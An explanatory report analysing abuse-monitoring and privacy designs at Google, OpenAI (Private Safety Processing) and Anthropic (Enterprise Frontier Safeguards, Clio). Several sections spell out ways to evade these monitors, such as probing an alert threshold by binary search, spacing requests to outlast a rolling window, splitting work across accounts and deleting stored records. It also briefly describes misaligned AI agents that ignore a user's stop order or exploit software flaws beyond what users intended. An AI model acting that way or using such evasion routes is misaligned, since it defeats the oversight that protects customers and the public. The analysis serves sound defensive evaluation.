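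The exceptions to Access Transparency apply here too. Google may also approve a request automatically to deal with an urgent outage, and it logs the approval as automatic. Staff might therefore open a customer's data without its consent, but the customer would be able to see this in the log.

Google signs each approved request. Google Cloud's *Validate an approved request signature* shows customers how to check the signature with a standard command-line tool. By default, Google holds the signing key, and customers copy the public key, the signature and the request from Google's website. The check catches a damaged or altered approval, but customers still rely on Google for everything they check. Customers can instead supply their own signing key, including one they keep outside Google's cloud.

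Either way, the signature covers only the approval. A valid signature does not prove that the engineer opened only the approved file, or that nobody opened the data without requesting approval.

The access records themselves have no such signature. Their documented fields include no hash, link to the previous record or inclusion proof, so customers get a feed without cryptographic proof.

A feed is still useful if the customer keeps its own copy. Google lets customers send the records to their own security software, and once a record is there, Google can't quietly change it. This has much the same effect as Schneier and Kelsey's paper printout. But the copy may not convince anyone else, because Google could deny having sent a particular record and a dishonest customer could invent one. Signed roots and witnesses would settle such a dispute, but they would not reveal an access that Google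 never logged.

Google relies on internal controls to prevent unrecorded access. Google Cloud says that staff can't open customer data without another person's approval, and that software reviews the access logs for suspicious activity, which a security team separate from the engineers investigates. Independent auditors also check the controls and may see evidence that customers can't, but customers then have to trust the auditors' conclusions.

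Customers who hold their own encryption keys outside Google can also receive a reason each time Google's systems use a key. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* warns that the reason may be missing because of a temporary error or a bug.

### An insider with a valid login

In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. They alleged that one of the two, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, had looked up private data on more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015, although his job didn't require it. He had left for Saudi Arabia before he was charged.

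Prosecutors could hardly have counted the lookups if Twitter's systems had not recorded them. A hash chain would have added little, because altered records were not the main problem. Asking why a maintenance engineer was opening about 30 strangers' accounts a day, or requiring a colleague's approval for each one, would have helped more. With a feed like Google's, users could have learned of the access, but only after he had seen their data. A critic of the Saudi government would also have had no way to dispute an entry that listed abuse review as the reason.

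A hash chain can reveal later changes to a logged reason for access, but it can't show whether the reason was true when it was entered. Customers can check a support case number against their own records, but only the provider knows whether an internal investigation was real.

As with Anthropic's log, a customer can test for missing entries by requesting accesses itself and checking that each one is logged. If a fault makes the system miss a random 10% of accesses, 22 tests have about a 90% chance of exposing it, since the chance that all 22 are logged is 0.9^22, or about 0.1. This method doesn't detect deliberate concealment, because the operator knows which accesses the customer requested and can make sure to log those.

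The log also cannot show what a reader did with the data. A reviewer who memorises the price of a planned takeover, or photographs the screen, leaves the same record as one who closes the file and forgets it.

These logs help only if someone reads them. Google's customers can set an alert for when the number of staff accesses passes a chosen limit. A similar alert for each employee at Twitter might have caught thousands of lookups by one engineer. It would be much less likely to catch someone who knew which account they wanted and opened only that one.

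## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing: alerts without the content

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for spotting misuse that develops over many requests, without letting OpenAI staff read any of them. Software reviews a customer's stored prompts and responses together. If it finds something suspicious, OpenAI receives a narrow signal, which is an alert that gives only a category and a severity. The customer receives a more detailed alert.

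Anthropic's retention rule lets approved reviewers open a flagged conversation, whereas PSP leaves that review to the customer. In a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

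### From a request to an alert

Suppose programmers at a hospital software company use an OpenAI model through the API. One request is for a way to list the devices on a network. An hour later, another is for the default passwords of a brand of infusion pump, and a third is for a script that copies files out in small pieces. A security engineer might make any one of these requests at work. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a similar example from OpenAI, in which each conversation looks like ordinary research but together they suggest an attempted cyberattack.

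OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request on its own. PSP keeps prompts and responses in encrypted storage so that automated systems can examine related interactions together. OpenAI doesn't define "related" in its preview. Comparing only requests from the same programmer would miss an attack split between two programmers, but comparing everything sent by the whole customer organization might combine one person's network question with a colleague's unrelated script.

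Suppose the software flags the three requests as a pattern. OpenAI might then see "cyberattack, high", and would use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The company gets the full alert and can look up the requests in its own records. It can choose to share some of those records with OpenAI, either to appeal what it thinks is a mistake or to help investigate abuse it has confirmed.

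OpenAI does not list the possible penalties in the preview. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, describes a mild one that isn't specific to PSP. OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. If the flag is wrong, this does less damage than closing the account, but a security tester might not realise why the model had become less helpful.

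PSP can also look for harmful actions that no human intended. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI to Enhance Safety Processes for Paid Tool Customers* reports that OpenAI wants it to deter hacking attempts by misaligned AI agents as well as by people. An agent's command to delete a file may look normal until the software detects that the user told the agent to stop ten minutes earlier. The customer is the likely victim in such a case, so it has good reason to act on the alert.

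### The customer keeps the history

OpenAI documents two forms of the system. The first is zero data retention (ZDR) with PSP, for which customers must set up storage that they control and meet further technical and operational requirements. "Zero" refers to what OpenAI keeps, but someone still has to keep the history because, as Gogia points out, a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

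A bank that already records its own API traffic may notice little change. But a law firm that chose ZDR so that no copy would remain after the request now has to create one. Someone could steal that copy, or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. The firm would at least know about the demand and could fight it, unlike the API customers whose data a court made OpenAI preserve in 2025 in a dispute they were not involved in.

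Disk space should cost little. A million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each would take up about 300 gigabytes a month. It is harder to secure a history of everything the company's staff have asked the model. In its preview and data-controls documentation, OpenAI doesn't say how long customers must keep this history. The retention period affects both the risk of theft and whether PSP can detect attacks carried out slowly.

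The arrangement also changes who might read an employee's prompts. The reader may now be the employer's security team or a manager instead of an unknown reviewer at OpenAI, which some people would like less.

OpenAI has to rely on a record held by the customer it is monitoring. An insider with administrator rights could delete the request about infusion pumps before the software reviewed it. OpenAI could guard against this by keeping a hash of each request, combined with a random number so that nobody could confirm a guess at the text. If a request were missing or altered, the customer's record would no longer match the hashes. OpenAI does not describe such a check in the preview, and it would have to persuade customers that keeping hashes is compatible with "zero retention".

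### Private Retention, formerly Eyes Off

In the second form, Private Retention with PSP (previously called Eyes Off), OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages.

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer, after written notice, and to use Private Retention instead. It can use Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content, only if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk, but it states no such condition for Private Retention. It could therefore move every ZDR customer of a new model to Private Retention by notifying each one in writing. The result would resemble Anthropic's 30-day rule, but without human reviewers.

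How much OpenAI would store is less clear. It says in general terms that it will retain customer content. In its notes on the Decisions endpoint, it says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, under the same policy as the Responses endpoint.

Sampling protects privacy, but it makes slow attacks harder to see. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 10% of the requests that its classifiers didn't flag. An attacker who sent 300 variants of a prompt would leave about 30 in the sample, enough to reveal the repetition. But PSP needs at least two requests to find a connection, and an attacker who sent only five harmless-looking ones would have about an 8% chance of leaving that many. The real sampling rate may be higher, and OpenAI could sample whole sessions, which would make such attacks easier to detect.

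Private Retention covers only the two main text endpoints and Decisions, so it excludes some endpoints that ZDR customers can use, such as live voice and embeddings, which turn text into numbers for searching. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum may send patient data to eligible endpoints even though OpenAI retains that data. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that approaches like PSP might make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, depending on how providers implement them and what regulators advise.

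A customer that moves from ZDR to Private Retention loses some legal protection, because OpenAI again stores content that a court could order it to preserve.

### Who holds the key

In August OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with customer-controlled keys. OpenAI's personnel would have no copy of the keys and so could not read the content. By November its documentation described Private Retention differently, saying OpenAI would exclude content from human review "unless required by applicable law".

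If OpenAI's staff had no way to decrypt the content, a legal demand would not enable them to read it, so the exception suggests that OpenAI has, or could obtain, some means of access. The exception might refer only to images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review under every arrangement, but its wording is broader.

Private Retention may also be a different product from the one OpenAI was developing in August. The old name, Eyes Off, fits a rule about who may view content better than it fits encryption that only the customer can undo. OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management feature does encrypt content with keys that customers keep in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service. But OpenAI says that this applies to application state and doesn't mention abuse monitoring logs, where Private Retention puts the content.

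Even when the customer holds the key, OpenAI's software has to decrypt the content to review it. Employees without a copy of the key might still be able to change what the software does with the decrypted data.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | Encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages |
| Who sets it up | The customer | OpenAI, after written notice |
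| Who controls the key | The customer, according to the August preview | Not stated in the data-controls documentation |
| Review by OpenAI's staff | None, apart from flagged images | None unless the law requires it, apart from flagged images |

A company considering Private Retention should ask for a contract that specifies who controls the key and whether OpenAI can read anything after the customer withdraws the key.

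### What forty possible alerts can reveal

OpenAI does not give the number of categories or severities in the preview. If there were ten categories and four severities, 40 different alerts would be possible, and each would convey log2(40), or about 5.3 bits, if all were equally likely. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A 2,000-character page of plain text takes up 16,000 bits, about 3,000 times as much, so one alert can't contain a patient's record or a clause from a contract.

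Most sessions should produce no alert, which conveys very little. If one session in 1,000 triggers an alert and all 40 kinds are equally common, the average information per session is

−0.001 log2(0.001) − 0.999 log2(0.999) + 0.001 log2(40) ≈ 0.017 bits

At that rate, OpenAI would learn about two kilobytes from a million sessions.

An alert of only a few bits can still reveal sensitive information. For example, a start-up secretly developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus might set off several alerts for biological weapons. OpenAI has to connect each alert to an account to act on it, so it would know the company's name as well as the category. Someone who saw the alerts could guess what the company was working on. Shiina and colleagues make the same point more generally: restricted outputs still convey information about users and may reveal more than intended.

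The alerts also get less protection than the prompts. OpenAI's ZDR promise covers customer content, and an alert without content is metadata. Customers can pay OpenAI to keep their content in a chosen region, such as Europe, but that option doesn't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which includes metadata without customer content. A German bank's prompts could therefore stay in Europe while a record of its cyberattack alerts went elsewhere.

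### Twenty questions

The 5.3-bit figure assumes that everyone knows what "cyberattack, high" means. In practice, the detector, which OpenAI controls, determines the meaning. If OpenAI could change the detector without anyone noticing, it could make high severity mean "yes" and low severity mean "no" in answer to any yes-or-no question about the content.

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Suppose someone at OpenAI wanted to know which company a bank's client planned to buy. They could number a list of a million companies, write each number in binary, and program the detector to report one digit of the target's number in each alert. If each alert could be any of the 40 possible kinds, they would need to send only four, because 40^4 is 2.56 million. If the software can send an alert at any second in an hour, the timing can convey another 11.8 bits.

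There is no sign that OpenAI has rigged its detectors to spy on a customer, and copying the prompts as they arrived would be easier. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so software under the company's control already handles every prompt. The narrow signal protects customers from curious employees and from hackers who get into the alert database, but it offers much less protection from whoever controls the software.

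However, storing the history creates another risk. Under ordinary ZDR, a new detector can examine only requests that arrive after OpenAI installs it, but with PSP it can also search earlier ones. If a government wanted to know which companies had asked about a subject last month, OpenAI's software would have records to search. A customer that controls the storage could cut off access, though OpenAI might then stop serving it.

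The full alerts give customers some protection, because a bank that received 20 cyberattack alerts about a takeover memo would want an explanation. But they protect the customer only if it receives every alert that OpenAI does, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the preview how a customer could check this.

### Fixing what an alert means

OpenAI could publish a fixed list of categories, with a definition of each, and announce changes before they took effect. A customer could then object if a "cyberattack" alert pointed to a memo about a merger. Publishing definitions would help attackers somewhat, but OpenAI could keep the exact thresholds secret. Sending alerts in batches at set times would remove most of the information in their timing.

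A published list wouldn't prove that the detector followed it. To help prove this, OpenAI could run the detector in a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated hardware that lets customers verify which program is running through remote attestation. If OpenAI changed the detector, the attested fingerprint would change too. Shiina and colleagues note that attestation doesn't establish that a program behaves well, so customers or an auditor they trust would still have to examine the program.

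Examining a detector is difficult because it may be a language model, and nobody can read a model's rules the way a programmer reads code. An auditor could test it instead. If 10,000 varied takeover memos produced no alerts, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the detector flags fewer than three in 10,000 memos of that kind. The test could still miss a detector built to react to one company's name.

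Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) documents this kind of technology. It describes the protected AMD and NVIDIA hardware, how the system generates an attestation and how to verify one. The paper concerns AI features in a messaging app, not the monitoring of business customers, but PSP's detectors could use similar methods.

OpenAI mentions neither attestation nor a public list of categories in its preview or its data-controls documentation. Shiina and colleagues describe PSP's signals as predefined and bounded, but those limits are weaker if the provider can redefine the signals later. Tetali, whose team builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, calls the use of attestation and similar methods for safety "an open area of exploration". OpenAI's documentation refers to a technical white paper on PSP, which a customer assessing the system should check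 for a list of categories and the procedure OpenAI must follow to change them.

### False alerts that OpenAI cannot check

Critics can object that OpenAI has given up its best way of telling false alerts from true ones. Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare. A reviewer who reads the prompts can dismiss many of the false ones, but one who sees only "cyberattack, high" has little evidence for judging whether an alert is false.

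OpenAI answers that customers can investigate using their own records and share evidence if they wish. This works well when the customer is honest. The hospital software company knows whether it asked a programmer to test infusion pumps, while an outside reviewer could only guess. If a thief has stolen its API key, the company has as much reason as OpenAI to find out.

The answer is much weaker when the customer is the attacker. A front company set up to run cyberattacks will deny wrongdoing, as an innocent company would, so OpenAI learns nothing from the denial. OpenAI approves customers for ZDR individually, which should keep many such companies out. A harder case is a business that resells the model to thousands of users and would lose income by reporting the ones who pay it most.

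Sharing evidence helps customers appeal, but only some honest customers can do it. Suppose 100 customers appeal and ten of them are misusing the model. If 90% of the honest customers can produce convincing records and 20% of the dishonest ones can fake them, then 81 honest and two dishonest customers win their appeals. Of the 17 who lose, nine are honest. Those nine are likely to include customers with the strictest duties of secrecy, such as law firms and defence contractors, for whom ZDR matters most.

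OpenAI would also need to know that the records were genuine and complete, since a customer could leave out the request that made the others look suspicious. The hashes that could expose deleted requests would help here too, because OpenAI could check a shared prompt against its hash without having kept the prompt.

Investigating alerts takes staff time. A company with 100,000 sessions a day and a false-flag rate of 0.1% would get about 100 false alerts daily, enough to occupy one person full-time at five minutes each. A large bank has staff for this, but a start-up may have nobody, or may send the alerts to the engineer whose requests caused them. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it, and considers verification a harder problem than building the system.

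OpenAI can still measure its detectors without reading PSP customers' content. It could test them on default API traffic, where its staff may read flagged prompts, and ask PSP customers to report which alerts were wrong. Both methods are limited, because ordinary customers send different requests than hospitals and security firms do, and PSP customers have an incentive to dispute correct alerts about themselves.

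Some safety decisions, such as whether to call the police, are too urgent to wait for an appeal. When OpenAI's staff considered calling the police about a ChatGPT user in 2025, they could read what she had written. PSP would not have changed that case, because it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT. But if someone described a planned shooting through a PSP customer's chatbot, OpenAI would have only a category and a severity, too little to judge whether the threat was credible and imminent. The customer would have to read the conversation and decide whom to call.

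### One attack, several customers

PSP should help against an attack split between several accounts if they all belong to one customer, because one store can hold their history. It is harder to see how PSP would help if attackers used accounts belonging to three unrelated customers, perhaps with stolen keys.

Each customer's prompts would be in separate storage. To connect them, OpenAI's software would have to compare one company's content with another's, which many customers would dislike even if no person saw the content. OpenAI could instead combine the alerts. But an attacker who divides the work carefully across accounts may stay below the alert threshold in each one, so there would be no alerts to combine.

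OpenAI could have its software report weaker signals or describe the suspected technique in more detail. Either change would make distributed attacks easier to find but would also reveal more about innocent customers. OpenAI doesn't say in the preview whether its software may compare different customers' content.

### Rollout and missing figures

In August OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. Its documentation described both forms by early November. PSP is for eligible API and business customers. The data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans stay the same, according to The Next Web.

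OpenAI has also continued to offer ZDR to eligible API customers, subject to approval, on GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Anthropic at first ended ZDR for its most capable models, then restored it temporarily for some customers.

OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alert rate for PSP in its preview or data-controls documentation, so customers can't tell from these documents how much the stored history improves safety. Brown and colleagues found a moderate gain from adding memory in their tests on simulated traffic, but PSP could do better or worse. OpenAI could measure PSP's gain by running it on default API traffic alongside the existing checks and counting the attacks that only PSP caught.

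## Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: the customer holds the records and reviews the alerts

On 1 September 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI previewed its system, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). With EFS, customers can keep their prompts and responses in their cloud accounts. Automated systems still search those records for misuse that develops over many requests, but the customer's security staff review the alerts. Anthropic built EFS for companies that couldn't accept the 30-day retention rule it had imposed on its most capable models in June.

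Most companies want to know if a thief or a dishonest employee is misusing their account. But a company that deliberately misuses the model would receive the alerts about its own misuse and have a strong incentive to ignore them.

### From a conversation to a Safety Case

Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 under EFS. The bank's prompts and Claude's responses go into storage the bank rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon. The bank encrypts them with its own key, decides who may open them and keeps the access log. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage. One of them must hold the content briefly before that, but the article doesn't report for how long.

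Automated systems analyse what Anthropic calls a "rolling window" of traffic, in which new requests replace older ones. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also catch AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

Anthropic didn't say in September how long the window is, as Help Net Security pointed out, and attackers could take advantage of a short one. Suppose the software needs five related requests in one window to recognise a pattern. If the window is seven days, an attacker who sends one request every two days never has more than four in it, and can finish a 20-step operation in 38 days. If the window is 30 days, the attacker can still stay under five by waiting eight days between requests, but the same operation takes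 152 days.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can fetch the alert from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into the software that collects the bank's other security alerts. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

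Anthropic had not mentioned this report in its September announcement. The report's value depends on what it must contain. If "false alarm" is enough, Anthropic cannot tell whether the investigation was careful.

OpenAI's system alerts the customer and also sends a signal to OpenAI, so even if the customer does nothing, OpenAI learns that its software has flagged a possible attack. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer. It doesn't say whether it also receives copies of the flags or a count of them. Anthropic may learn even less from Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, because the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

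### What the banks asked for

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as globally systemically important. It worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks.

Many of these firms objected to Anthropic holding their data, even securely. A company that adds another trusted data vendor has to notify all its customers, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Keeping the records in a cloud account the company already uses avoids much of that work.

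The firms also wanted their own staff to review flags, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. The firms already had people trained and cleared to read this material.

Their concern about the monitoring itself was whether Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulatory standards. Anthropic responded by giving customers control over how their data is reviewed. This helps a bank show its regulator who can read which data, but it doesn't help the bank show that the detectors work.

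Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic published many similar endorsements, but Help Net Security notes that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers, which can find staff to review another queue of alerts more easily than a small hospital can.

### Three options and one bill

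Customers decide separately whether to store the records themselves, hold the encryption key, and use fully automated review. Each option protects against something different, so a customer who wants full protection needs to choose all three.

| Option | What it gives the customer | What remains if the customer chooses nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-owned storage | Records in its own cloud account | Provider staff might still review flagged records |
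| Customer-managed key | The power to make stored records unreadable | The provider still stores the records |
| Fully automated review | No provider staff reading its content | The provider still holds the records and the key |

Anthropic said in September that EFS needed "no Anthropic human review", which is weaker than banning such review. Pogorelec describes a firmer rule in November, under which staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the content, and nobody may use it to train models or classifiers.

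A bank can confirm for itself that the records are in its account and that its key encrypts them. Its access log should also show if an unfamiliar account tries to read them. The bank has to trust the provider about what the software does with the content after reading it, and about whether the first copy has been deleted.

EFS is free, and turning it on doesn't change the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits. The customer still pays its cloud provider to store, read and write the records, and for any data that leaves the provider's network.

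Storage may be the smallest part of that bill. In the earlier example, a customer's million requests a day took up about 300 gigabytes a month. Suppose its cloud provider charges 2.3 cents a month to store a gigabyte, half a cent per thousand writes and 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves the network. Storage then costs about $7 a month and writing the records costs $150. If the monitoring software runs outside the network and rereads all 300 gigabytes every day, moving the data adds $810 a month, and the customer doesn't control how often that happens. If the cloud provider runs the analysis itself, most of the transfer charge should disappear.

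### A thief with a stolen key

EFS should work best against stolen credentials. Suppose an engineer at an insurance company accidentally publishes an API key, and a thief uses it to probe other companies' networks. The Safety Case goes to the insurer, which has a strong motive to act because it is paying for the thief's requests and its name is on the account.

It can also ask the engineer whether the requests were theirs and, if not, cancel the key within minutes.

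Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Pogorelec, an AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept the victims' stolen credentials from one session to the next. Software that compares sessions has a better chance of noticing this behaviour than software that checks each request separately.

The thief may have stolen more than an API key. With an administrator's login to the insurer's cloud account, the thief could delete the records, or the Safety Case itself, before anyone saw them. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping the records in an account with separate administrators and copying every Safety Case to another system as soon as it appears.

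If the insurer is slow to respond, Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block individual requests that look harmful, but they don't stop a thief who only wants free use of an expensive model for ordinary work. Anthropic could suspend the account, but that would also stop the insurer's legitimate work.

### A dishonest employee

Suppose the insurer's own engineer uses Claude to write malware. The alert again goes to the insurer's security team. The insurer will want to investigate if the engineer is attacking it. Large companies already monitor staff for this kind of risk, and Anthropic says these companies wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

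The motive is weaker if the engineer is attacking someone else. The company could dismiss the engineer and tell nobody, since a public case might bring lawsuits and embarrassment. That would end the misuse on the company's account, but the victim might never hear of it and the engineer could continue elsewhere.

The engineer might also work in the team that reads the alerts. If any of eight analysts can close a case alone, a dishonest one only has to open it before the other seven. A company can prevent this by requiring two people to close a case, or by sending copies to a separate group such as internal audit. These controls are up to the customer, and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement that it requires them.

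Here too, Anthropic can block individual requests in real time, but a careful engineer can split the malware into requests that each look harmless. If the software detects the pattern later, stopping the engineer depends on how honestly the customer investigates its own staff.

### When the customer is the attacker

The system is weakest when the people who receive the alert are also responsible for the attack. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive a Safety Case about its own operation. It could report that the alert was a false alarm, or not report at all.

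The alerts might even help a dishonest company avoid detection. Suppose the software raises a Safety Case once an account has made some fixed number of related requests, between 1 and 100. By testing 50 first, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, the company could find the exact number in at most seven trials and then keep its real operation just below it. Anthropic could make this harder by varying the threshold or delaying some alerts, but delays would also hurt honest customers trying to stop a thief.

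Anthropic's first defence that doesn't depend on the customer is to refuse such companies access to EFS. Applicants fill in a form so that Anthropic can confirm their eligibility, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing it doesn't guarantee access. This should keep out most newly created front companies, but it is less useful against an established firm whose managers later decide to misuse the model.

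Real-time classifiers also apply to every request, whoever stores the records. On the day it announced EFS, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that interrupt users less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. Many of the interventions that no longer occur were probably mistakes, since developers had complained about them. But if some were correct, an abusive EFS customer now faces weaker real-time checks and also reviews its own alerts.

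Information about misuse can also come from outside sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse, and says the company bans the accounts involved. For example, a security firm that traced an attack to Claude could report it to Anthropic. Anthropic's investigators would normally then review the account's activity to learn what the attacker did. With an EFS customer, they couldn't read the stored conversations unless the customer shared them, so they might have to decide whether to ban the account using only the firm's report and metadata.

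Anthropic could close part of this gap with software that suspends an account after several serious Safety Cases, without any employee reading a prompt. But false flags would cut off some innocent companies, and someone would have to review the evidence when they appealed.

Software companies that build products on Claude are a more common problem than front companies. Suppose a Safety Case points to one of a software company's clients. Let L be what the company would lose by reporting the client, P what it would lose if Anthropic discovered that it had concealed the misuse, and q the chance of that discovery. On financial grounds alone, it should report the client only if

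L < q × P

If the client pays $200,000 a year and the chance of discovery is 5%, honesty is the better financial choice only if discovery would cost at least $4 million. A large company that depends on Claude has more than that to lose, but a small one may not. A front company that can reopen under a new name has almost nothing to lose.

Anthropic said in September that it was working to support such products for customers eligible for EFS. It didn't say whether alerts would go to the software company or to the client using its product. Sending them to the client would protect the client's privacy, but if the client were the attacker, the software company wouldn't find out about the problem.

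### Deleted records, withdrawn keys and ignored alerts

A customer that controls the records can also delete them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. A law firm might delete a conversation at a client's request, or an attacker might delete one to hide a pattern. The monitoring software can't analyse deleted records in either case. If a customer's policy allows records to be kept for only three days, a 30-day monitoring window covers only three days of data.

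Anthropic could detect the simplest deletions by counting records. If its servers answered 100,000 requests on Monday and the customer's storage holds records of 99,400, 600 are missing, and software can work this out without anyone reading them. Detecting altered records would require hashes, as it would in OpenAI's system. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions neither check and sets no minimum period for keeping records.

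Withdrawing the key has the same effect on every record at once. A bank that suspects a break-in would want to do this immediately, which is much of the reason to hold the key. If Anthropic kept serving the bank afterwards, the bank would in effect have zero data retention (ZDR) on a model that normally doesn't allow it. An attacker could withdraw its own key to get the same result.

AWS already rejects requests to Fable from Bedrock customers that have forbidden retention. Anthropic could likewise refuse new requests until the customer restored the key. The bank could then protect its old records, though its service would be interrupted, and nobody could use the model unmonitored for long. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcement or its policy on Covered Models whether EFS works this way.

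Those two documents also don't set a deadline for customers to review a flag or a penalty for ignoring one. AWS comes closer in its general rules for Bedrock, under which it may email a customer about its use of the service if AWS's systems detect a possible violation, and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. A customer could still respond promptly but dishonestly, so AWS would have to judge whether the answer was true.

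### The rollout and the temporary exemption

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Pogorelec lists it as available through Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with storage at Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Anthropic had also promised support for its programming tool Claude Code and for Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec lists neither.

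The beta added some details, including the format of the alerts and who runs the analysis on each cloud. Anthropic published an article on using EFS with ZDR, and eligible organisations receive instructions for getting started. Pogorelec's summary gives no detection rate, false-alert rate or window length. A bank needs at least the false-alert rate to decide how many people to assign to Safety Cases.

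Until EFS is available to them, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may offer the same terms to their eligible business customers if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic names misuse as one reason it might withdraw the arrangement.

This exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for retention. In mid-August the company called retention essential, and 18 days later it waived the requirement for some of its largest customers before the replacement was ready. These customers may well be less likely to misuse the model on purpose, but their credentials are as attractive to thieves as anyone's, and Anthropic had given credential theft as a reason for keeping records.

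The exemption on Bedrock runs until 31 December 2026, giving customers 38 days from the start of the beta to switch to EFS. After that, AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS's documentation, written before the beta, describes customer-owned storage and customer-managed keys only as plans. Anthropic has not published an end date for customers who buy directly from it, and says only that the arrangement is for "a limited time".

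## Clio: summaries of usage in place of reading conversations

Clio, an earlier Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many people's conversations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer systems produce alerts about one customer at a time. Clio groups conversations by subject and writes a short description of each group. Staff can then learn from these descriptions how people use or misuse Claude, without opening a conversation. The *Clio* paper (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows overall patterns in web searches.

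Clio reduces how much people need to read, but Anthropic still stores the conversations under its usual retention rules, and a model reads every conversation in the sample.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose someone asks Claude to improve a CV. A small model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, called "facets", such as what task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details, so it might write that the user wanted help with a job application. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

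Another program turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the conversations into k clusters around central points. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private details. Finally, a model acting as a privacy auditor rates each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2, which indicates that they contain private information.

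| Score | Who the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request to improve a CV, with the CV included |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | A letter inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside café |
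| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 1,600 hours.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 subjects, in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the subjects, then matched each group to the best-fitting subject. This put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing.

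On a second set of 19,488 invented conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for safety work. The researchers think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, because it affected both the test conversations and the summaries. Some of the categories also overlapped.

Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. Long conversations about several topics caused the most trouble, because the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

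To test privacy, the researchers ran the auditor at three stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% after the first summary. None of the cluster descriptions that analysts would see scored 3 or below.

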